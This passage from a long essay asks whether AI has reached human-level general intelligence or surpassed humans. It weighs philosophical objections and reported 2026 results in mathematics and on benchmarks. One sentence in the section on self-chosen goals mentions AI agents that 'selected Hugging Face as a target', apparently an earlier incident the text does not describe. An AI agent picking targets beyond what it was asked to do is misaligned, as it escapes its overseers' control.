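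Their main argument is about evidence. In the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they observed that nobody peers into other people's heads to verify that they understand. We infer it from how they talk, behave and solve problems, and Chen and colleagues wanted the same standard for AI. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that they considered:

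- The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

They held that the leading models had already reached the first two tiers. Evidence for the first tier came from a March 2025 experiment in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. Later in 2026, AI proved open conjectures, which bears on the third tier.

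It is reasonable to judge AI by its behaviour, but the same behaviour may not mean the same thing in a machine as in a person. Legg and Hutter pointed out that people who use IQ tests assume the test-taker isn't just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. That is a safe assumption about a person, but a computer might earn a respectable score and be nearly useless at everything else. Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection by looking at many unrelated abilities, since a separate trick for each becomes less plausible as the list grows. Still, the blog post *Turing cycles* argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities, so the answer to their question is yes in one sense and no in another. That seems right, and it makes their subtitle, "The evidence is clear", too confident.

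#### Bodies

Chen and colleagues also replied to critics who think intelligence requires a body. They argued that people would call an alien intelligent if it contacted them by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this didn't make him less intelligent.

These examples show that a mind can exist without much movement, but not that it can exist without life, because Hawking was alive, the brain in the vat is alive, and the alien presumably is too. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar point in the comments on Daily Nous, saying he would more readily infer intelligence from an alien's behaviour than from a computer's, since the alien would presumably have evolved in somewhat the way we did.

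Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence needs grounding, a connection between symbols and what they mean. They hold that having a body is enough to provide grounding but not necessary. If they are right, the relevant question about an AI is what its words connect to. A coding agent that runs a program and sees it crash plausibly has some grounding for "crash", but much less for "hunger".

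### Turing's reply to Lovelace

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives the best-known answer to the complaint that machines originate nothing. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had seen no evidence that a machine could think for itself, and that this didn't mean none could. He added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could in principle have done so too.

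Turing then considered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who can be certain that his own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". A composer learns harmony from teachers and other composers' scores, and then writes a new symphony. If the symphony is still original, then dependence on training data can't by itself make a machine's work unoriginal.

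Another version of the complaint is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He responded that being surprised takes such an act whether the surprise comes from "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". But a book can surprise its reader without being intelligent, so this response weakens his own case as well, and surprise is poor evidence either way.

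Turing had a better explanation of why people find the complaint convincing. He thought they were assuming that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. If that were so, working out consequences would be worthless, and a machine that only followed instructions could never tell its programmer anything new. But a mathematician can know every axiom of arithmetic and still not know whether some statement about prime numbers follows from them. Turing also described a small program, entirely his own work, that ran on the Manchester computer and replied to any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

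Turing expected machines to become intelligent with people's help. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but he thought the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that education needs only some means of two-way communication between teacher and pupil.

### What people owe to other people

Turing thought that humans, too, need teachers to develop intelligence. In a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *Alan Turing*, he wrote that the isolated man "does not develop any intellectual power". In his view, a person spends about twenty years absorbing other people's techniques and may then add a few discoveries. He therefore regarded the search for new techniques as the work of the whole human community.

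The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued for a similar conclusion from explorers who died where local people lived. In 1845 Sir John Franklin led two Royal Navy ships into the Canadian Arctic. *Franklin expedition lead exposure* recounts that ice trapped them off King William Island in September 1846. The 105 men still alive in April 1848 left the ships and headed south for help, and all of them died. Inuit had lived in the Arctic for centuries. There is no reason to think that they were more intelligent than Franklin's officers, but they knew how to find food and keep warm.

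Franklin's case is not conclusive evidence, because researchers have found raised levels of lead in the men's remains, and poisoning may have contributed to their deaths. *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010) reports that the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen credited his success in reaching the South Pole in 1911 to what he had learned from Inuit during an earlier two-year survey. His party ate fresh seal and penguin, as Inuit practice suggested, while Robert Scott's expedition relied on biscuits and tinned meat. Amundsen depended on other people's knowledge, and it was intelligent of him to use it well.

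Some cultural knowledge goes beyond what a clever person could work out alone. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* reports Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. Less thorough preparation can leave too little cyanide to taste but enough to cause serious harm over the years. A cook who reasoned that some of the work was pointless and skipped it might therefore slowly poison the family. The same article argues that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by many people over generations, produces better solutions than any single genius could invent. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, similarly tie human achievement to huge communities of knowledge, which language, especially writing, made possible.

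A good doctor relies on the work of thousands of dead researchers, and patients don't conclude that only the researchers were intelligent. This is a problem for the argument that AI's intelligence belongs to the people it learned from. Intelligence depends on what someone can do with inherited knowledge. Legg and Hutter asked whether a library is intelligent because it contains so much knowledge. On their definition it isn't, because an agent has to use knowledge effectively.

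#### Using knowledge in new situations

Some critics reply that language models can't apply what they have absorbed to genuinely new situations, because they only interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have seen. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) pressed this objection but conceded that most human work, including most science, is interpolation too. Another pointed out that it is hard to tell what counts as interpolation outside toy cases.

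Suppose a system has seen 100 examples, each described by a single number. A new example drawn in the same way has a 99 in 101 chance of falling between the lowest and highest numbers seen, so the system almost always interpolates. If 200 independent numbers describe each example, the chance that a new one falls within the range seen on all of them is (99/101)^200, or about 2%, and the other 98% of new examples fall outside it on at least one. Real texts vary in far more than 200 ways, though not independently, so calling everything a model does "interpolation" is a poor guide to how new its answers are.

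Training on text leaves gaps. A contributor to Leiter Reports wrote that law professors who study language models say the models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The suggested explanation is that models learn from published opinions, while judges often have reasons they don't write down. A person who learned law only from books would have the same weakness, so the example shows the limits of one kind of education rather than an absence of intelligence.

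#### How much teaching a learner needs

People also learn from far less data than language models do. Chen and colleagues replied that someone who takes ten years to become a chess master is as good at chess as someone who takes one year. Elisa Freschi, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought this missed the scale of the difference. She argued that an infant learns a language from so little data that it must be recognising patterns, while a model learns it through the sheer quantity of data.

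The chess comparison works for skill but not for the ability to acquire skills. If Legg and Hutter are right that intelligence includes learning quickly, the faster learner is more intelligent in that respect, even when the two play equally well. Language models' enormous need for data therefore counts against them, because it means they learn inefficiently. It would count just as much if the data had come from weather stations instead of people.

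### Having something to lose

The objection that nothing matters to an AI conflates the ability to solve problems with having something to lose, two properties that usually occur together in animals. Turing separated them when he described teaching his child machine with punishments and rewards. He defined a reward as a signal that makes the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and he noted that this definition doesn't "presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine".

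Haugeland connected caring with understanding in his example of the mother whose child is late home. He may have meant that a reader who cared about nothing would get such a story wrong, for instance by failing to predict that the mother will telephone the child's friends. In that case caring affects performance, and one can test for its absence. Language models answer questions of this sort well. Or he may have meant that an indifferent reader would miss something even if every answer was right. That may be true, but the reader would then lack an experience of concern, not the ability to reason about the story.

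Whether an AI has anything to lose still matters, because if nothing can go well or badly for a system, nobody can wrong it by switching it off. A contributor to Leiter Reports suggested that people ask whether AI is intelligent largely because they want to know whether to treat AI systems as moral patients, beings whose interests count. This would explain why people in the debate find it so hard to separate being intelligent from having something to lose. Someone who takes "it is intelligent" to mean "it has rights" has an extra reason to resist the first claim.

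### Whether intelligence requires self-sufficiency

The argument from dependence needs a premise that connects dependence with intelligence. The plainest version is that nothing is intelligent unless it can function without others.

A baby fails the test of self-sufficiency, since it dies unless someone feeds it. A baby's intelligence is still developing, but an accountant in Tokyo also depends on strangers for water, food, electricity and medicine, and might not survive long if they all disappeared. She is plainly intelligent, so self-sufficiency isn't necessary for intelligence. Many bacteria survive without help from thinking beings. Legg and Hutter remarked that if survival or number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Few people would accept that conclusion, so self-sufficiency isn't enough for intelligence either.

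The argument from dependence requires only that self-sufficiency be necessary for intelligence, so the example of the accountant is enough to defeat it. The example of the bacteria counts against the further idea that intelligence consists of looking after oneself.

Dependence is also the wrong sort of property to count against intelligence. If the accountant gets lost in a forest, she becomes less likely to survive but no worse at finding errors in a balance sheet. If every technician left a data centre, the models there would answer questions as well as before until something broke. Crawford would object that intelligence doesn't exist independently of its surroundings. But even if she is right, AI currently has the surroundings it needs, as the accountant does in Tokyo.

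Followers of Jonas have a better reply, which is that they never asked for complete independence. The accountant buys her lunch from someone else, but she digests it herself, and her body uses it to repair its own cells. Nobody replaces her parts as technicians replace chips. The example of the accountant doesn't address this real difference, but it is less clear why the difference should matter to intelligence. A patient may think as clearly as ever while a dialysis machine does the work of the kidneys and a ventilator does the work of the lungs. These patients still have living brains, so they don't prove that a mind could exist without any self-maintenance. But they make it harder to see what self-maintenance contributes to thinking, beyond keeping the thinker alive.

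#### Applying the test to whole species

A critic could repair the premise by applying it to species. The accountant depends on other people, but humanity as a whole doesn't depend on any other intelligent beings. AI as a whole depends on us.

The repaired premise fits today's facts, but it would give strange results if those facts changed. Suppose that in fifty years nobody can run a power grid or grow enough food without AI. Humanity would then fail the test, even if everyone was as clever as people are now. It would be odd to say that people had stopped being intelligent because they depended on AI for power and food.

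A species' independence also depends partly on its population size. *Human major transitions from the perspective of distributed adaptations* describes human adaptations that are spread across a population and last only while it is large, dense or well connected enough. If a disaster left a few hundred scattered survivors, humanity might lose skills it needed and die out, even though no survivor had become less intelligent.

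It is also hard to decide what to compare with a species. A contributor to Leiter Reports doubted that "an LLM" is a single thing, since people draw the lines between models or between conversations. One could count all AI systems together, or count them along with the people who build them, much as Farrell and colleagues place large models within human culture. People and AI together are as self-sufficient as humanity ever was. The result of a test for intelligence shouldn't depend on which of these groupings someone prefers.

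Humanity built up its culture with no outside teacher, while AI started from human culture. This is a reason to doubt that AI could have reached its present abilities alone, and perhaps that it could continue alone. But it doesn't show that AI lacks those abilities, because it concerns only how AI acquired them.

#### Requiring self-chosen goals

The other repair replaces self-sufficiency with self-direction, so that a system is intelligent only if it chooses its own goals. Chen and colleagues granted that language models don't form independent goals or start acting unprompted as people do, and that coding agents typically wait for a user, but they denied that this counts against their intelligence. In their view, the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers correctly but only when asked, would count as intelligent.

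Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, found this argument far too quick. He wrote that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in response to new situations and pursuing them adaptively. He has a point, because Chen and colleagues' oracle example only assumes what they needed to show. Whether the repair succeeds depends on what "choosing" a goal means.

If independence means choosing goals without any outside influence, people lack it too. Nobody decides to feel hungry, and most ambitions are partly shaped by parents, friends or rivals. If it means setting smaller goals on the way to a larger one, AI agents already do this, as they did when they selected Hugging Face as a target. One contributor to Leiter Reports argued that doing one thing in order to achieve another is what separates a skill from a dumb habit. The contributor saw no barrier in principle to AI having this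 ability, and thought the question could be settled without first deciding whether AI is conscious.

In the demanding but reasonable sense, setting one's own goals means deciding what is worth doing in the long run. Adults do this and current AI seldom does it unless asked, so the critics have found a real gap. But picking a good problem is a cognitive task, so by Chen and colleagues' own definition, a system that does it badly lacks part of general intelligence. The problem is then that AI may lack an ability, not that someone else sets its goals. Turing and the other codebreakers at Bletchley Park spent the war on ciphers that their superiors told them to break. They could have chosen other problems, and being told which to work on didn't make them less intelligent.

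### The charge of mimicry

Several critics of the *Nature* article make a different complaint, that behaviour can't distinguish real intelligence from a good imitation. Maudlin's example is an enormous look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It could pass any typed test, yet only the people who wrote it would be intelligent. Nobody could build one, because 30 characters can form about 10^1477 different texts of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin rightly answers that the size doesn't affect the logic. If the table is possible even in principle, then intelligence requires more than producing the right outputs.

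The example is a weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence of intelligence. The table isn't intelligent because it only retrieves answers that somebody has already stored. A language model is far too small to store a reply to every conversation, so it has to compute most of its answers. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be smaller than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

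Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that Chen and colleagues' definition of intelligence begs the question. They define it by "cognitive" tasks, but "cognitive" often means "requiring intelligence", so he considers the definition circular. He also considers it too broad. A miner who defined gold as a yellow metal couldn't use this definition to show that he had found gold, because pyrite (fool's gold) is yellow too. Likewise, a definition that a mere simulation could satisfy can't show that AI has real intelligence. Chen and colleagues can easily avoid the circularity by listing the tasks, such as doing mathematics or using language. The objection about gold is more serious, because they have to argue that broad competence is a sign of intelligence and can't make it true by definition.

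A miner can tell gold from pyrite with further tests, because gold is much denser. Feser doesn't propose a similar test for AI, because he thinks we already know the answer from how computers work. Stage magicians use sleight of hand, so nobody has to investigate whether they are doing real magic, however good their tricks become. Feser argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so better programs give only a more convincing simulation.

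Brain cells, too, respond to electrical and chemical signals rather than to meanings. If responding only to physical form rules out understanding, then either people don't understand anything or there is more to human thought than what brain cells do. Feser, who defends a traditional philosophy of the soul, can accept the second possibility, but many of his opponents can't. One of his readers asked how people could learn meanings from physical interactions with one another if meaning isn't physical. Feser's account of intelligence also doesn't support the argument from dependence. He describes intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. By this account, a being that could do all this would be intelligent even if people had to feed and repair it.

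In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature* itself, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as equally mysterious black boxes, a symmetry he calls "fictitious". Our concept of intelligence comes from people, and scientists don't fully understand how human minds work. But engineers designed language models and know the principle they operate on, the statistical prediction of tokens. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. In his view, establishing artificial general intelligence would require evidence that the mechanism alone can't fully account for a system's behaviour.

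Vannacci is right that knowing how something came about can change what its behaviour shows, but token prediction explains less than he suggests. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners to reproduce, which explains why brains exist but not how a chess player finds a move. Similarly, the fact that training rewards accurate prediction doesn't explain what steps a model takes to solve an equation. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the original article, told Johnson that researchers had built highly capable systems without understanding why they had succeeded. Vannacci's test would also imply that people are not intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, because the mechanism alone would then account for it.

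### If performance defines the singularity

Even if the critics are right that AI only imitates intelligence, computers able to do any human job, or to make revolutionary discoveries unaided, would have massive consequences, as one of Feser's readers pointed out. Unlike a simulated storm, which doesn't get anyone wet, a simulated proof in which every step follows is a real proof. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion would also still hold, because if a machine that imitates a brilliant engineer produces a better machine, that better machine is real and can produce another.

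The dispute therefore does not affect definitions of the singularity based on performance, the speed of progress or a loss of human control. It does affect Riemer and Peter's test, which requires AI to exceed human intelligence, and it may affect Vinge's account, which describes computers that would "wake up".

Feser's argument sets no limit on what AI will be able to do. He expects more data and better algorithms to make the simulation more convincing, and he names no task at which it must fail. The same reader suspected that he does believe in such a limit. If so, an AI that did the supposedly impossible task would refute his view.

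A contributor to Leiter Reports complained that comparisons between AI and people ignore how much more energy, memory and data AI uses. The contributor likened them to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. This is a fair warning against concluding that AI thinks as we do, but people affected by AI still have to worry about what it does, however little it resembles a human mind.

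Chen and colleagues' conclusion wouldn't establish a singularity even if they had proved it. They claim that language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do, not that the models surpass people. *Turing cycles* notes that people often use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence", the technology that was supposed to bring about the singularity, but Chen and colleagues keep the two apart.

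## Whether AI has surpassed human capacities

A claim that AI has surpassed human capacities can mean at least five things:

- AI does better than the average person at some tasks.
- AI does better than the best person at some tasks.
- AI does better than the average person at every task.
- AI does better than the best person at every task.
- AI does better than humanity working together.

Writers on the singularity have used different standards for comparing AI with humans, without saying which. When Musk wrote that AI is superhuman at many things, he was comparing it with the best people at some tasks, a standard that a pocket calculator meets in arithmetic. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to outperform the best person at every intellectual task. Kurzweil compared the machines of 2045 with all human intelligence combined.

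Good's standard requires a machine to outperform the best humans in every intellectual activity. Nobody has ever met it, since the best mathematician alive is not also the best novelist and the best trial lawyer. An AI that falls short of it may still be far more capable than any one person.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers test six abilities and score each from 0 to 100. They test a large sample of adults, find the best person in the world at each ability, and test two AI systems called Prodigy and All-rounder.

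| Ability | Average adult | Best person | Prodigy | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 5 | 90 | 95 | 20 |
| Programming | 5 | 95 | 85 | 30 |
| General knowledge | 40 | 85 | 98 | 60 |
| Following a film | 80 | 98 | 75 | 85 |
| Learning a new job over some months | 70 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| Cooking in a strange kitchen | 75 | 98 | 10 | 80 |

The AI system Prodigy beats the best person in the world at proving theorems and at general knowledge, but it is worse than the average adult at following a film, learning a job and cooking. Another system, All-rounder, beats the average adult at all these tasks but never beats the best person at any of them. Neither system surpasses the best person at every task. A system can therefore surpass the best people at some tasks without surpassing the average adult at all of them, or surpass the average adult at every task without surpassing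 the best people at any.

The choice of abilities matters as much as the scores. If the researchers had tested only the first three, Prodigy would have outscored the average adult on every ability tested.

The table doesn't show whether AI has surpassed humanity, because organisations can do things that none of their members could do alone. No single engineer knows how to build an airliner, for example. The table also leaves out AI's advantage in numbers, since a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. AI might therefore produce more than a whole profession does, even if no copy were as good as the profession's best member.

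### Mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI has surpassed the best people at something important comes from mathematics. Solving an open problem is better evidence than passing an exam, because somebody already knows the exam answers, while every mathematician who tried the open problem has failed to solve it.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, since the two diagonals are longer. Erdős thought that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n for very large n, and the model showed that it can grow faster than he believed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.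 In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about which formulas have shortcuts that had been open since the late 1970s. For a square table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms, with more than three million for a table with ten rows. A well-known shortcut gives the determinant without writing out every term. The new proofs show that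 the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

Three days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

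ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some easily found zeros, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is ½. Riemann had found that the function is closely connected to the irregular spacing of the prime numbers (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million.

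Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, not a subtly different one. Several independent programs also checked the logic, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

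The Riemann hypothesis is true, but it is less clear whether AI surpassed humans in proving it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one where combining two ideas looked possible. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Vinge called this kind of partnership intelligence amplification. The proof shows that a mathematician with Claude could do what no mathematician had managed alone, but not whether Claude could have done it without Alpöge. Mathematics in 2026 may be where chess was for some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, when a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer alone. In chess today, the human player adds little or nothing.

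Williams reports that mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI and had shown it to colleagues months before. If the proof is correct, he reached the same result at about the same time.

Nobody yet knows how original the AI-assisted proof is. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". AI has now done some of the best work in mathematics if the aim is to find out which statements are true, but people still have most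 of the work to do on this proof if the aim is to understand why they are true.

The speed of this progress surprised experts. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of the year. Yudkowsky wrote that a proof of the hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is a good reason for alarm only if mathematical skill carries over to other tasks, and Williams doubts that it necessarily does. Models that settle the hardest questions in mathematics might still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

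### Exams and paid work

AI companies usually report progress as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The problems in Tier 4, the hardest set, can take a specialist days or weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on Tier 4 as 98%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

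Humanity's Last Exam is a broader test, which Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes as 2,500 questions across mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. When the exam came out in early 2025, the best score was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. No individual could come close to this, since an expert on ancient inscriptions, for example, would not know how to answer the questions on organic chemistry. The score shows that the model has broader expert knowledge than any one person, but not that it knows things no person knows, because each question's author knew the answer.

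Neither test resembles a job, but the Remote Labor Index comes closer. It gives agents real projects that freelancers have done for pay and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for the model Fable 5, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

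A client who gave every project to Fable 5.2 would still get worse work than a freelancer's in most cases. But the freelancers do this kind of project for a living, and most adults couldn't produce an acceptable architectural drawing or product animation. The model is therefore probably far better at these tasks than the average person, though worse than the typical professional. Even a score of 100% wouldn't prove that AI had surpassed the professionals, because a result that only equals theirs counts as a success.

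There is a similar gap in software. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model's change to an open-source program is good enough for the project to accept. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

Epoch also tested AI on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models eleven tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that their successors also fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

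A model can score near the maximum on FrontierMath and still fall short at planning a research project. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty according to what earlier models could do rather than what people can do. They also prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and companies sometimes train models for the test. Real work also requires finding out what the job is. For example, a graphic designer at Epoch has to know which chart the institute published last month and what its readers tend to misread, and nobody writes all of that into the request.

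### Everyday and physical tasks

AI performance is worst documented on the tasks that most adults find easy. Some of these tasks are now done on a computer, where AI does well. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software through the screen, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model.

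In physical tasks, the best results come from a language model controlling a robot. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of Fable 5.2 controlling robots that solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model steers a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 did better than the other leading models and most AI systems built specifically for robots. It also improved at tasks that nobody had trained it to do.

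These results are impressive for a program that mainly handles text, but the comparisons are only with other machines. Some household tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, are easy even for a six-year-old. Until someone publishes a comparison of a robot and an ordinary person on a long list of such tasks, it is reasonable to assume that the average adult is much better at them.

Definitions of AGI often avoid this problem by leaving out physical work. Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He pointed out that this excludes dealing with the physical world and other people. It also excludes most whole jobs, since computer work is usually only part of a job. Even so, he found areas where the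 model fell well behind people. He wrote that these gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

### Scoring AI ability by ability

One way to find such gaps is to give AI the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists based on which test results tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

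| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each broad ability breaks down into narrower ones. Storing long-term memories, for example, includes recalling the gist of a story after a delay and following a user's corrections over time without reminders. Both models scored zero on this broad ability, as one would expect of systems whose weights stay fixed while they run.

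GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, because the test covers only what a well-educated adult can do, from arithmetic to calculus. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher. The score measures whether AI matches a capable ordinary person at every mental task, and exceptional ability in one field can't make up for a gap in another.

Adding up the ten scores still hides how serious a gap is. A system could reach 90% with no long-term memory at all, and a person in that condition would need constant care. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, each expressed as a fraction of full marks, then

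AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. Smaller values of p penalize uneven scores more. With p = ½, GPT-5 gets about 49%. As p approaches zero, the result becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so the zero for storing memories brings the total to zero. The measure combines the results over a range of p because no single value is obviously correct. The fair choice of p depends on how well other abilities can compensate for a missing one. An agent that keeps good notes can partly make up for a poor memory, which is an argument against the lowest values of p.

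*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, praises Hendrycks and colleagues for using existing theory to determine their list of abilities, so that nobody can drop those on which a favoured system does badly. It finds one important ambiguity in their definition, which is whether a system must act unprompted or need only perform when prompted.

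The models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on this test. Their results on other tests, particularly of reasoning about new problems, suggest that they would score higher overall than GPT-5. A score of 100% would require a real solution to long-term memory, which the experiments on continual learning have not yet produced.

### The Marcus and Brundage list

Marcus is one of the many co-authors of *A Definition of AGI*, but when he wrote in July that the singularity had not arrived, he used a different standard, taken from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide, and separate systems built for each task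 don't count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, laugh in the right places and explain the characters and plot | No decisive result |
| Do the same for a new novel, reading between the lines | No decisive result |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | No decisive result |
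| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | No decisive result |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Probably not met |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human involvement | No decisive result |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human involvement | No decisive result |
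| Make Nobel-quality, paradigm-shifting discoveries with little or no human involvement | Close |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

In July Marcus counted no more than two that AI could do. Results since August have strengthened the case for three of them.

The strongest case for AI is in converting written proofs into a form that a computer can check. After a mathematician raised concerns about this task, Marcus and Brundage agreed on a test in which AI must convert the proofs in 20 papers from different fields and succeed on all 20. Nobody seems to have run exactly that test. But according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and that proof is much longer and harder than one in a typical paper.

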